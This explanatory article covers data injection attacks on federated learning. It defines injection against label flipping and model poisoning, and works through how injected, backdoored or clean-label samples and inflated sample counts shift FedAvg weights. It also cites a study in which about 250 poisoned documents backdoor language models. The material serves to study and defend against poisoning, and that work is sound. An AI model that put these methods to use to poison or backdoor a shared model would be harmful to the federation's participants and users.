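# Data injection in federated learning and control over several clients

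## Federated learning and the points where an attacker can enter

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients. Clients may be devices such as phones or organisations such as hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to train on what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting any of it.

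*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), reports that Google uses federated learning in its Gboard keyboard and that Apple uses it for keyboard suggestions and for recognising "Hey Siri". The survey separates two settings. In the cross-device setting, the clients are between a million and ten billion phones or small sensors. The server picks 50 to 5,000 of them for each round, and any one phone will probably take part only once in training a given model. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are 2 to 100 organisations, and most of them take part in every round. An attacker who holds a single client may therefore be insignificant in the cross-device setting but very powerful in the cross-silo setting.

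### One round of training

At the start of each round, the server selects some of the available clients (a phone might be available only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi). It sends them the current global model and a training program, which each client runs on its local data. The program uses stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of samples, calculates which way to move each of the model's parameters to reduce the error on that batch, moves them slightly, and repeats the process with the next batch. Each client then sends its update to the server, which combines the updates to produce the global model for the next round. Avent and colleagues estimate that a typical phone application takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, spread over one to ten days.

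The standard rule for combining is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Write $w_t$ for the global model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the selected clients, $n_k$ for the number of training samples on client $k$, and $w_{t+1}^k$ for the local model that client $k$ ends up with. The new global model is a weighted mean of the local models:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k \, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}$$

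Since the weights $p_k$ add up to one, the server can just as well work with updates, that is, with the differences between the local models and the global model they started from:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k \, \Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$$

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this second form, with weights that add up to one over the selected clients. (The original pseudocode sums over all clients and leaves unclear what happens to those the server did not select.) The second form is more useful for thinking about attacks because it isolates a single client's contribution. Client $k$ moves the global model by exactly $p_k \Delta_k$.

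An equal-weight variant gives each of $M$ selected clients the weight $1/M$. Avent and colleagues present it for the case where all clients hold the same amount of data, which makes it equivalent to the weighted rule. When the amounts differ, the two rules assign different weights, and under equal weights a client doesn't get a larger share of the mean by holding more samples.

In one experiment, McMahan and colleagues divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, equally among 100 clients, giving each 500. The server selected 10 clients per round, so each selected client had a weight of 500/5,000, or one tenth. If one client's update raises a parameter by 1 and the other nine leave it unchanged, the global model's parameter rises by 0.1. If one of the ten selected clients instead held 5,000 images and the other nine still held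 500 each, the large client's weight would be 5,000/9,500, or about 53%, under FedAvg, but would stay at 10% under equal weights.

In the original experiment, each client made five passes over its images in batches of 50, or 50 small steps per round. The global model reached 85% accuracy on test images after 2,000 rounds. Each round used a random tenth of the clients, so any one client would have taken part in about 200 rounds.

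Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not obviously produce a useful model. If every client takes part and makes a single step using all its data, the weighted mean of the local models equals the result of one step on the pooled data, because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients. Once clients make many steps between averages, this equality no longer holds in general, and the evidence that averaging works is experimental. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two performed badly when they had started from different random parameters, but it did better on the full training set than either network when they had started from the same ones. FedAvg likewise gives every selected client the same starting parameters in each round.

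The formula includes no check on the quality of an update, so a harmful $\Delta_k$ is averaged in the same way as a helpful one. Most practical software still works this way. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms from industry and universities. All 14 offer FedAvg, and the list shows no security guarantee for 11 of them. The other three include some form of robust aggregation, a family of rules for combining updates that are designed to limit the influence of outliers.

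### Why the server cannot inspect the data

The server in federated learning cannot inspect the training data, as a company that trains a model on centralised data can, because the raw data stays on the clients. Privacy is usually the reason for choosing this design. McMahan and colleagues point out, for example, that the text people type on a phone includes their passwords. In June 2025 the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) announced a joint report on federated learning with the European Data Protection Supervisor, and named health as a sector where training without centralised data strengthens protection (*The Agency and the European Supervisor analyse the benefits and challenges*, 2025).

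The updates the server receives carry some trace of the data. An update never contains more information than the samples behind it and generally contains much less, but even that can be revealing. For a model that works from simple word counts, the non-zero entries of a single gradient show which words the user typed. Some systems therefore also hide the individual updates through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only their combined total. More than half of the industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues examined do not use it. On those platforms, the server can examine each client's update but not the samples. It also has no direct way to count the samples, which matters when the count sets the weight of the client's update.

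A server without access to the data might still try to recognise tampering by its effects, assuming that honest clients resemble one another. How far they do depends on whether the data is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that all samples on all clients are independent draws from the same distribution. Splitting a shuffled data set among the clients, as in the 100-client example, comes close to this, since each client gets about 50 images of each of the ten classes. In the notation of McMahan and colleagues, the expected value of the loss $F_k(w)$ on client $k$'s data then equals the loss $f(w)$ on all the data, so every client trains towards roughly the same model. In the non-i.i.d. case, $F_k$ may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$.

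Real clients are non-i.i.d., and in several ways at once. Avent and colleagues list the main ones:

- The inputs differ. People who write the same words have different handwriting.
- The mix of labels differs. Photographs of kangaroos come from Australia and from zoos.
- The same label covers different inputs. A parked car in winter has snow on it in some places only.
- The same input gets different labels, for instance because two people would finish the same sentence differently.
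- The amounts differ, sometimes vastly.

Researchers mostly have to create such differences artificially, because benchmarks like CIFAR-10 were not made for federated learning and have no natural division into clients, as Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*. A common method is to divide the data among clients by label. McMahan and colleagues sorted a set of handwritten digits so that most clients held only two different digits. With one choice of training settings, a network that needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on i.i.d. data needed 229 rounds when the data was divided this way. Skewed data does not always slow training. When the same team trained a model on Shakespeare's plays with one client per speaking role, it reached its target in 41 rounds, against 192 for a shuffled version of the text. They suspected this was because a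 few roles had very many lines.

An honest client with unusual data sends an unusual update, and an attacker may do the same. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, warn that outlier-detection methods may struggle to tell the two apart. Results on evenly shuffled data, including the 100-client example, therefore show only the easiest case for the server.

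### Where an attacker can enter

Pustozerova and Mayer name three parts of a federated system that an attacker might compromise: the clients, the server and the channels between them. Dividing the client further is useful because an attacker who can affect a client's data does not necessarily control its software. An attacker can enter at five points along the path from the data's origin to the global model.

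| Point of entry | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data before it reaches the client | Influence over what the client records | Some samples or their labels |
| Data stored on the client | Write access to the client's storage | Any local sample or label, and the number of samples |
| The client's training code | Control of the client's software | The update itself, whatever the data |
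| The update in transit | A position on the network from which to alter messages | The update, after honest training |
| The server | Control of the server | The global model directly |

The first of these is easy to overlook because it requires no break-in. A phone keyboard learns from whatever someone types on it, and a photo application may take its labels from which pictures the user deletes, shares or looks at again. Anyone who can influence that text or behaviour can therefore influence the training data. Avent and colleagues single out this situation, in which an attacker can influence data collection at the edge of the system but cannot directly alter the updates derived from that data.

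At the first two points, the prescribed training program still runs unchanged. It computes an update from the altered data, and the attacker has to accept the result. At the third and fourth points, the attacker can write the update directly. Such a client is called Byzantine, meaning that it is assumed to be able to send anything to the server. Some writers, including Chen and colleagues, use "Byzantine attack" more narrowly, for attacks that aim at general damage.

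Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. An attacker with full control of a client can read the global model whenever the server selects that client, and can adapt the attack as training goes on. One who only plants data upstream doesn't get a copy of the model this way, and may have to choose the samples in advance.

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues sort attackers into insiders, who belong to the system, and outsiders. They class data poisoning as open to both groups and update poisoning as the work of insiders. The second classification is slightly too narrow, because someone who intercepts an honest client's update on the network need not be a participant. Data poisoning is indeed open to outsiders, and it deserves separate study largely because the attacker may never have to join the federation. An attacker who does want to join can register fake clients and fill them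 with any kind of data.

An attacker who controls the server can put any behaviour into the global model without involving clients. Avent and colleagues set this case aside because, they argue, the remedies look much the same as in other forms of distributed training. An honest server that receives some dishonest contributions is the more instructive case.

### What an attacker may want

Some attackers want information, such as whether a particular person's record was in a client's training data. Others want to change the model's behaviour, and they have three kinds of aim.

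An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy without aiming for particular errors. The attacker may want to make a service useless. Chen and colleagues add that participants who lose confidence in the model may withdraw from the federation, which damages it further.

A targeted attack causes specific errors that the attacker has chosen. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues give the example of a driving system that learns to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Pustozerova and Mayer mention that an attacker in a smart city might want to manipulate prices that follow demand.

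A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen trigger. Avent and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars, causing the model to label them as birds. The attacker can then add the mark to any picture of a green car to have it labelled as a bird. The trigger can also occur naturally. If the model learns to label every green car as a bird, the colour is the trigger and nobody has to alter the picture.

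Avent and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" as two names for the same attack, whereas Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list backdoors as a separate kind. The distinction is useful because the two can affect test accuracy differently. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes, so an attack that made the model wrong on every image of one class would lower overall accuracy by at most ten percentage points, but checking accuracy class by class would reveal it. A backdoor with an artificial trigger need not lower accuracy on ordinary test images at all, because none of them contains the trigger. The categories can still overlap, since a targeted attack on a feature present in every input is in effect an untargeted one.

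Poisoning is any interference with training that is meant to change the resulting model. *PRoVeFL* (2026), a paper on secure ways of combining updates, divides it into attacks that manipulate the client's local data and attacks that manipulate the update the client sends.

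## What counts as data injection

In data injection, an attacker adds samples to a client's local data, and the client then trains as usual. Most researchers would accept that description, but they use the term loosely. Some apply it to altered samples, others to false model parameters, and sometimes it covers data poisoning as a whole. These differences matter when comparing results, because a defence that works against one of these attacks may not work against another.

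### How researchers use the phrase

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) divides attacks on training data into injection, which adds new inputs, and modification, which changes existing data. It puts tampering with the learning algorithm in a separate category, logic corruption. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) orders these attacks by how much access the attacker has. An attacker who injects data can add samples but has no access to the existing data or the algorithm, while one who modifies data has full access to it. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses almost the same scheme.

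The ladder of attacker access suits a company that collects its data in one place, since outsiders can usually send in samples more easily than they can edit the database. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider injection the more realistic threat for this reason. The ladder suits federated learning less well, because someone who has taken over a client can probably read, edit and delete its samples, and may still choose only to add some. This attacker has enough access to modify data, but the attack is better classed as an injection, because that describes what was done to the data rather than what the attacker could have done. Lu and colleagues already separate access from action. The attacker in their main experiments knows the training data and the model but can only add samples.

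Hasan (2023), in *Security and Privacy Issues of Federated Learning*, writes that data injection "can be considered a subcategory of data poisoning". That fits the older usage, but Hasan does not keep to it. An earlier passage defines poisoning attacks in general as injecting malicious data into clients' training sets, which makes injection the whole category. The figure that accompanies the discussion of data poisoning shows something else again: a system of 15 clients in which the malicious ones upload parameter values that are random or the opposite of the true ones. No training data changes in that experiment. (Hasan's further remark, that injection might give a malicious client control over several clients' local models, concerns the attack's reach and not its definition.)

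In *GShield*, a paper on a defence for federated learning, Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) list label flipping, data injection and backdoors as three types of data poisoning. They describe injection as an attempt to modify specific samples by injecting anomalous or irrelevant data points, which conflates changing existing samples with adding new ones. Although they refer in the abstract to clients that "inject manipulated data", their threat model covers only label flipping. The 43% to 65% improvement they report in accuracy on the attacked class is therefore not evidence of how the defence handles added samples.

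Much of the confusion comes from the verb "inject", which can mean adding samples to a dataset, content to a sample, or parameters to a federation. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) counts inserting a new section into an existing file as data injection. In *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024), an attacker "injects" imperceptible watermarks into training examples. Some researchers who work on detecting malicious participants use "data injection" for participants that send false parameters to the server. It is clearer to call the watermarked examples and modified files altered samples, and to call sending false parameters model poisoning.

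The US standards institute NIST (2025) does not use the phrase "data injection" in the main categories of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It defines data poisoning as control of part of the training data "by either inserting or modifying training samples", and model poisoning as control of the model and its parameters. Under these definitions, data injection is data poisoning by inserting samples.

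Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, divide data poisoning differently, into label attacks, generated samples, external data and collusion. The generated samples come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other until one produces realistic imitations, in this case of other clients' data. External data comes from outside the distribution the model is meant for, and may be pictures from another field or plain noise. An attacker would often add such samples to a client's own data but could also replace that data with them, and the categories do not distinguish the two. Collusion means that several clients take part, and it can accompany any of the other attacks. A survey titled *Federated Learning* (2024) does not separate adding from replacing either, since its "sample poisoning" covers noise,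 patterns and additional malicious examples.

### The definition

Lu and colleagues give a formal statement for ordinary, centralised training. The developer has a clean training set $D_{tr}$, the attacker adds a poisoned set $D_p$, and the developer trains on both:

$$w_* \in \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $w_*$ the resulting model. Lu and colleagues contrast this with attacks that perturb the data, where the poisoned set consists of the original samples with small changes, $D_p = \{(x_i + \sigma_i,\, y_i)\}$, and the developer trains on $D_p$ alone. All the training data may then be poisoned, which cannot happen when the attacker only adds to a clean set. They note that this seemingly minor difference can greatly affect how attack algorithms work and perform.

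In federated learning, a client stops well before it reaches the minimum of the loss, so the definition has to refer to the prescribed program instead. Let $D_k$ be the samples that client $k$ would hold without the attacker, $A_k$ the samples the attacker adds, and $\mathrm{Train}(w, D)$ the model that the prescribed program produces from starting point $w$ and data $D$. In a data injection attack, the client trains on an enlarged dataset and sends the resulting update:

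$$D_k' = D_k \uplus A_k, \qquad \Delta_k' = \mathrm{Train}(w_t,\, D_k') - w_t$$

The symbol $\uplus$ joins two collections and keeps repeated samples, which an ordinary union would merge. Every sample in $D_k$ remains, with its label unchanged. The learning rate, the number of passes over the data and all other settings stay as the server prescribed them. The program shuffles its batches at random, so the same data can lead to slightly different updates, any of which satisfies the definition. The attacker must also intend to change the model, so a software fault that stores a photograph twice isn't an attack, even though it adds a sample.

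Lu and colleagues measure the size of an attack as $\varepsilon = |D_p| / |D_{tr}|$, the number of added samples divided by the number of clean ones. The poisoned share of the enlarged dataset is smaller, at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If an attacker adds 100 pictures to a client's 500, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, but the poisoned share is 100/600, or about 17%. A "poisoning rate" of 20% on this client could mean 100 added pictures or 125, depending on which total the rate refers to.

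### Flipped labels, altered samples and clean labels

Label flipping turns a sample $(x, y)$ into $(x, y')$, which removes a correct sample and adds an incorrect one. The removal itself also affects training. Suppose a client has 500 pictures in ten classes, including 50 trucks. If the attacker relabels all 50 trucks as cars, the client has no correctly labeled trucks left to train on. If the attacker instead adds a copy of each truck with the label "car", the client has 550 pictures and every truck appears once under each label.

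The correct copies still count. Suppose a truck picture appears $a$ times with the right label and $b$ times with the wrong one, and the model gives it probability $p$ of being a truck and $1-p$ of being a car. The usual loss for these copies is

$$-a \log p - b \log (1-p)$$

and it is lowest at $p = a/(a+b)$. With one copy of each kind, a model that fits the client's data as closely as possible is undecided. The attacker needs more false copies than there are true ones to make "car" the likelier answer on that picture, whereas one flipped label is enough when the picture appears only once.

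Published descriptions often blur the difference between injecting new samples and changing the labels of existing ones. *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2024) refers to "the injection of training data with erroneous labels". NIST describes label flipping as generating training examples with incorrect or altered labels, and elsewhere describes an attacker inserting new samples under a label of their choice. This last attack is an injection with wrong labels. The term "label flipping" is more useful if it refers only to existing samples.

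Poisoning is called dirty-label when the attacker supplies samples with wrong labels, and clean-label when the labels are correct, usually because someone else assigns them. NIST gives the example of malware classification, where attackers can submit files to a threat intelligence platform but anti-virus signatures or other external methods determine the labels.

Correctly labelled samples can still mislead a model. NIST describes an early attack by Nelson and colleagues on a spam filter, in which the attacker writes spam that contains long sequences of words from legitimate mail. The training data correctly labels these messages as spam, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to block legitimate messages.

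With pictures the attacker can be less conspicuous. One method, which NIST credits to Shafahi and colleagues, is feature collision. The attacker starts from a correctly labelled base picture $b$ and a target picture $t$ that the model should later misclassify, and looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(t) \rVert^2 + \eta \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the network's internal representation of a picture and $\eta$ sets how closely the result must resemble the base. To a person, $x^*$ looks like $b$ and deserves the same label. Inside the network it lies close to $t$, so a model that learns the label of $x^*$ tends to give that label to $t$ as well. The attacker can put $x^*$ in place of $b$, which alters a sample, or add it alongside $b$, which is injection.

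NIST reports that clean-label backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned samples than attacks that change labels. Raj and colleagues consider clean-label attacks hard to notice but infeasible when client data is non-i.i.d., as it usually is.

Sameera and colleagues present clean-label and dirty-label attacks as two variants of label flipping. This can't be right for the clean-label variant, which by their own account leaves the labels alone. Whether the labels are correct and whether the samples are new are independent questions, and all four combinations exist:

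| | Correct labels (clean-label) | Wrong labels (dirty-label) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples added (data injection) | Spam filled with words from legitimate mail | Extra truck pictures with the label "car" |
| Existing samples changed | Training pictures with a faint watermark and their original labels | Label flipping |

### Backdoors cut across the methods

An attacker can teach a model the same backdoor in several ways. BadNets, which NIST calls the first backdoor poisoning attack, altered existing samples by putting a small patch on some of the training images and changing their labels to a class the attacker chose. An attacker can create the same backdoor through data injection by leaving the original images in place and adding patched copies. NIST also lists methods that add no samples. Compromised clients can send malicious updates, and someone with access to the model's design can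 build the backdoor into its architecture.

*GShield* lists backdoors alongside data injection, so an added picture with a trigger on it fits both categories. Raj and colleagues discuss backdoors under a separate heading from data and model poisoning, and *A survey on security and privacy of federated learning*, by Mothukuri, Parizi and colleagues, also treats poisoning and backdoor attacks as separate threats. These lists are usable as catalogues of what may go wrong, but not as classifications of methods.

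Lu and colleagues avoid the overlap by considering the attacker's power and objective separately. The attacker may be able to add samples or change existing ones, and an injection can serve a targeted attack, a backdoor or an untargeted attack. A backdoor with an artificial trigger also requires the attacker to place the trigger in an input to the deployed model, so it is of little use to an attacker who can inject training samples but cannot influence later inputs.

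### Hard cases

*An invented dataset.* An attacker registers a fake client and fills it with made-up pictures, so $D_k$ is empty and $A_k$ is the entire dataset. If the client runs the prescribed program, this is the extreme form of data injection. All of this client's data is poisoned, but the federation still has its clean data. If 100 genuine clients hold 500 pictures each, a fake client with 500 pictures adds 1% to their total.

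If an attacker compromises a hospital and replaces its real records with invented ones, the federation loses genuine data, so this is data poisoning by replacement rather than data injection. The server might receive the same update from a fake client, but the remedies differ. The server could have refused to register the fake client, whereas the hospital belongs in the federation and its real records are worth restoring.

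NIST describes detectors for attacks on industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant, so an outside attacker can mimic the signals of corrupted sensors during training to make the detector miss a real attack later. If a federated client collects such false readings in addition to its true ones, this counts as data injection whether or not the client's owner is honest, because the definition concerns only the data and the training.

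Replacing a true reading with a false one is data poisoning but not injection, because it gives the client no additional sample. If someone holds a heat source against a client's thermometer, the client records 60 degrees instead of 20, so the attacker has altered a sample before it was stored. The client cannot discover the change by comparing the two readings, because it never had the original.

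Outsiders have added poisoned data to real systems, though NIST does not present the examples it collects as federated ones. Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted near-identical samples of a ransomware family to mislead the malware service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from new material after their release.

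An attacker can inject data by duplicating genuine samples. Suppose the attacker adds nine copies of each of the 50 truck pictures on the client with 500 pictures. The client now has 950 pictures, and the share of trucks has risen from 10% to about 53%. Every added picture is real and correctly labeled, so inspecting them one at a time would reveal nothing wrong. The definition of data injection therefore has to count repeated samples. Repeating examples of a rare class is also a normal way to train on unbalanced data, and it is not an attack if the prescribed program does it.

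The attacker could produce the same mix by deleting 405 of the other 450 pictures, which leaves 50 trucks among 95. Deletion is not injection, and it does not clearly fit NIST's wording, "inserting or modifying". It also leaves the client with 95 samples instead of 950, which affects the client's weight under FedAvg. Raj and colleagues describe participants who train on a small dataset and pretend it is a large one to earn rewards. A false count alone is not injection either, because it adds no samples.

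If an attacker trains a model on false data on another computer and makes the client send the result, the attack is normally model poisoning, because the client did not obtain its update by the prescribed training. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes a backdoor attack in which the attacker trains on a mixture of correctly labelled and mislabelled data, then crafts an update that replaces the global model with the attacker's own. The mislabelled samples could also have been used in a data injection attack, but this attack falls outside the definition because the attacker crafts the update to replace the global model.

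The GAN attack in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) fails the test for a similar reason. The survey places it under data poisoning, but the attacker scales up the updates before sending them. An update computed on another computer counts as data injection in only one case, when that computer starts from the current global model and runs the prescribed program, with the prescribed settings, on $D_k \uplus A_k$. Data injection on the client itself could then have produced the same update.

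Many training programs rotate or crop images differently on each pass, a practice called data augmentation. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes an attacker who applies a trigger to harmless data immediately before the training algorithm uses it, leaving the stored data unchanged. The trigger need not be subtle, because developers do not typically collect or review augmented data, and storing it would require saving a new copy of the dataset for every pass. The paper treats this attack as a compromise of the training data. On a federated client, however, an attacker who tampers with the augmentation step has changed the prescribed program, so the attack is model poisoning.

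### Why the boundary matters to a defender

The definition separates attacks by what the attacker must interfere with, and different checks protect different parts of a client. Suppose the server could verify that every client ran the prescribed program on its stored data and sent the unaltered result. This check would catch scaled updates, replaced models and tampered augmentation, but it would miss injected samples, because the client would still have run the program correctly on its stored data.

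Checks on stored data can also miss added samples. If a client keeps a checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) for each labelled sample, it can detect later changes to a picture or its label. But new samples leave the old checksums valid, so to notice them the client needs a record of which samples should be there and where each one came from.

Screening for injected data also depends on who can see the data. One screening method NIST describes tests each sample and excludes it if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. In federated learning the server has no samples to test, so the client would have to do the screening. An honest owner whose device receives false readings has good reason to cooperate, but an attacker who owns the client doesn't and could report that the screening found nothing.

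*Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* reports a common view that model poisoning subsumes data poisoning, since poisoned data ends up as a changed update. An attacker who can send any update can send the one that injected samples would have produced, but some attackers can reach a client's data without being able to write an update, such as a person who can only email the client's owner. *Threat Modeling for AI* recommends working from the minimum capabilities an attack requires, so that a defender can identify every attack possible against a given system. A defender who considers only attackers who control a client's software would miss those who reach its data from outside.

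The choice also affects how many malicious clients a defender should expect. *FedVal* (2023) suggests that their share is likely to be higher in data poisoning, because access to the data alone is easier to get, and that an attacker with full access to both data and model would probably choose model poisoning. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is a reason to test defences against data injection with a larger share of compromised clients than in tests of model poisoning.

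## How injected samples change the shared model

An injected sample affects the global model only through the gradients a client computes on it, so one can calculate how much weight the sample carries under a given averaging rule. The effect of the injection also depends on which samples the attacker chooses.

### From one batch to the global model

Suppose an attacker adds 100 pictures to the client from the earlier example, which already holds 500. The training program shuffles all 600 and divides them into batches of 50, so an average batch contains about eight injected pictures. For each batch $b$ the client calculates the mean gradient of the loss $\ell$,

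$$g_b(w) = \frac{1}{50}\Big(\sum_{\text{genuine in } b} \nabla \ell(x,y;w) \;+ \sum_{\text{injected in } b} \nabla \ell(x,y;w)\Big)$$

and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

Every picture has the same weight in this mean, but some push the model much harder than others. Suppose the model gives a truck picture a 95% probability of being a truck and a 5% probability of being a car. With the usual loss, a copy labelled "truck" pushes the model's score for "truck" over "car" up with a strength of only 0.05, because the model's prediction is already close to that label. A copy labelled "car" pushes the same score down with a strength of 0.95, which is 19 times as hard. The pushes balance when there are 19 correct copies for every false one, which agrees with the earlier result that the loss is lowest at $p = a/(a+b)$.

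The averaging step is easiest to follow when every client takes part and makes one step on all its data, with learning rate $\eta$. A client with genuine samples $D_k$ and added samples $A_k$ then sends

$$\Delta_k' = -\frac{\eta}{|D_k|+|A_k|}\Big(\sum_{D_k}\nabla\ell + \sum_{A_k}\nabla\ell\Big)$$

FedAvg multiplies this update by the client's share of the data. If $N$ is the number of samples in the whole federation, including the injected ones, that share is $(|D_k|+|A_k|)/N$, and the client's contribution to the global model is

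$$p_k\Delta_k' = -\frac{\eta}{N}\Big(\sum_{D_k}\nabla\ell + \sum_{A_k}\nabla\ell\Big)$$

The size of the client cancels out, so every sample in the federation has weight $1/N$ whichever client holds it, just as it would if one computer had trained on the pooled data. With 100 clients of 500 pictures each, the 100 injected pictures make up 0.2% of the total of 50,100.

If the server selects only ten clients per round, the injected pictures make up 100 of the 5,100 pictures used, or about 2%, in the rounds where their client takes part. They are absent from the other rounds. The client takes part in about one round in ten, so the average is again close to 0.2%.

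An attacker who wants to lower general accuracy will probably achieve little with 0.2% of the data, but that percentage can be misleading for other aims. Suppose the 100 injected pictures are trucks labelled as cars. The federation holds 5,000 correctly labelled truck pictures, so the mislabelled ones are 2% of the total, and the model should still recognise trucks. But if all 100 are near-copies of one particular truck, they may easily outnumber the correctly labelled pictures that resemble it. With a backdoor, there is even less honest data to counteract the injected samples, because it may not include a single correctly labelled example of the trigger.

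There is some evidence from centralised training that a tiny share of poisoned data can compromise a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 250 poisoned documents compromised the models to a similar degree at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The experiments didn't involve averaging over clients, so the number 250 doesn't apply to federated learning, but they are evidence against the assumption that the effect of poisoned data must shrink in proportion to its share.

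### Equal weights

If the server gives each of $M$ clients the same weight, the client's size no longer cancels. After one step on all its data, the client contributes

$$\frac{1}{M}\Delta_k' = -\frac{\eta}{M\,(|D_k|+|A_k|)}\Big(\sum_{D_k}\nabla\ell + \sum_{A_k}\nabla\ell\Big)$$

In the example with 100 clients, the injected pictures make up one sixth of the data on a client that has one hundredth of the weight, so their share of the global step is 0.17%, slightly less than under FedAvg. The main difference is that adding more pictures can never raise this share above 1%, whereas under FedAvg 50,000 added pictures would make up half of the federation's data.

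Equal weights can also help an attacker. On a client with only 50 genuine pictures, 100 injected ones would make up two thirds of the local data and have 0.67% of the global weight. FedAvg would still give them about 0.2%. If the server uses equal weights, an attacker who can add only a few samples therefore does better on a small client.

### Several local steps

Clients normally take many steps between averages. If the server sets a fixed number of passes, a client with more data takes more steps. McMahan and colleagues give the number of steps as $E n_k/B$, for $E$ passes over $n_k$ samples in batches of $B$. With the five passes and batches of 50 from the earlier example, adding 100 pictures raises the number of steps from 50 to 60.

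Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, worked out what these extra steps do to the average. If client $i$ has the nominal weight $p_i$ and makes $\tau_i$ steps, its effective weight under FedAvg is

$$w_i = \frac{p_i\tau_i}{\sum_j p_j\tau_j}$$

Training then moves towards a model that minimises $\sum_i w_i F_i$, the clients' losses weighted by $w_i$, instead of the intended $\sum_i p_i F_i$. When each client makes the same number of passes over its data, $p_i$ and $\tau_i$ both grow with the size of its dataset, so its effective weight grows with the square of that size. *Better Methods and Theory for Federated Learning* (2022) gives this rule for the case where every client takes part in every round.

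Injecting more data therefore strengthens its effect in two ways, by raising the client's nominal weight and by adding training steps. The table gives the injected pictures' share of the total weight when one of 100 clients holds them, each client has 500 genuine pictures, and all clients take part.

| Pictures added | FedAvg, one step | Equal weights, one step | FedAvg, equal number of passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
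| 100 | 0.20% | 0.17% | 0.24% |
| 500 | 0.99% | 0.50% | 1.9% |
| 5,000 | 9.1% | 0.91% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 50% | 0.99% | 98% |

The 1% limit under equal weights no longer holds when clients with more data take more steps. A client's effective weight then grows with its number of steps, so each sample counts as it would in the pooled dataset. The shares in the "FedAvg, one step" column therefore also apply to equal weights in this case.

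The figures in the last column are approximate, and the largest are probably too high. They are calculated as if each additional step moved the local model as far as the ones before it, which is roughly true only when the steps are small. Wang and colleagues prove their simplest result for clients with the loss $F_i(x) = \tfrac12\lVert x - e_i\rVert^2$, exact gradients and a sufficiently small learning rate. A client with this loss covers the fraction $1-(1-\eta)^{\tau}$ of the distance to its own best model $e_i$ in $\tau$ steps. At a learning rate of 0.05, which they use in their simulations, 30 steps cover 79% of the distance and 60 steps cover 95%. Doubling the steps takes the client only about a fifth further, because it can't go past its own minimum.

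Random client selection also weakens the squared rule somewhat. *Better Methods and Theory for Federated Learning* points out that when a round includes a very large client, the server also divides by a larger total.

The squared rule no longer holds if the server prescribes the same number of steps for every client instead of the same number of passes. Wang and colleagues propose another remedy, FedNova, which, before averaging, divides each update by the number of steps that produced it. They designed it for honest clients with unequal datasets or computing speeds. Under data injection, it brings the effective weight of an injected sample back to about $1/N$.

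### Dataset sizes that the server cannot check

Under FedAvg, the server relies on each client to report how many samples it used. In data injection, the client runs the prescribed program and reports the true count, which includes the injected samples. If the attacker can also inflate the count, the injected samples gain more weight. For example, if the client with 600 pictures reports 1,800, its weight rises from 1.2% to 3.5%, and the share of the injected sixth of its data rises from 0.2% to 0.58%.

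A client that overstates how much data it holds can harm the shared model even when its data is genuine. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, simulated 100 clients with non-i.i.d. data and had one client report three times its true amount. The server selected ten clients per round. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 2.58% under FedAvg and by 3.2% to 3.79% under three other federated algorithms, and it fluctuated more during training. If the ten clients held equal amounts of data, the false report would raise one client's weight in a round from 10% to 25%. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to that client's unusual data, which pulls the model away from what suits the others when it gets more weight.

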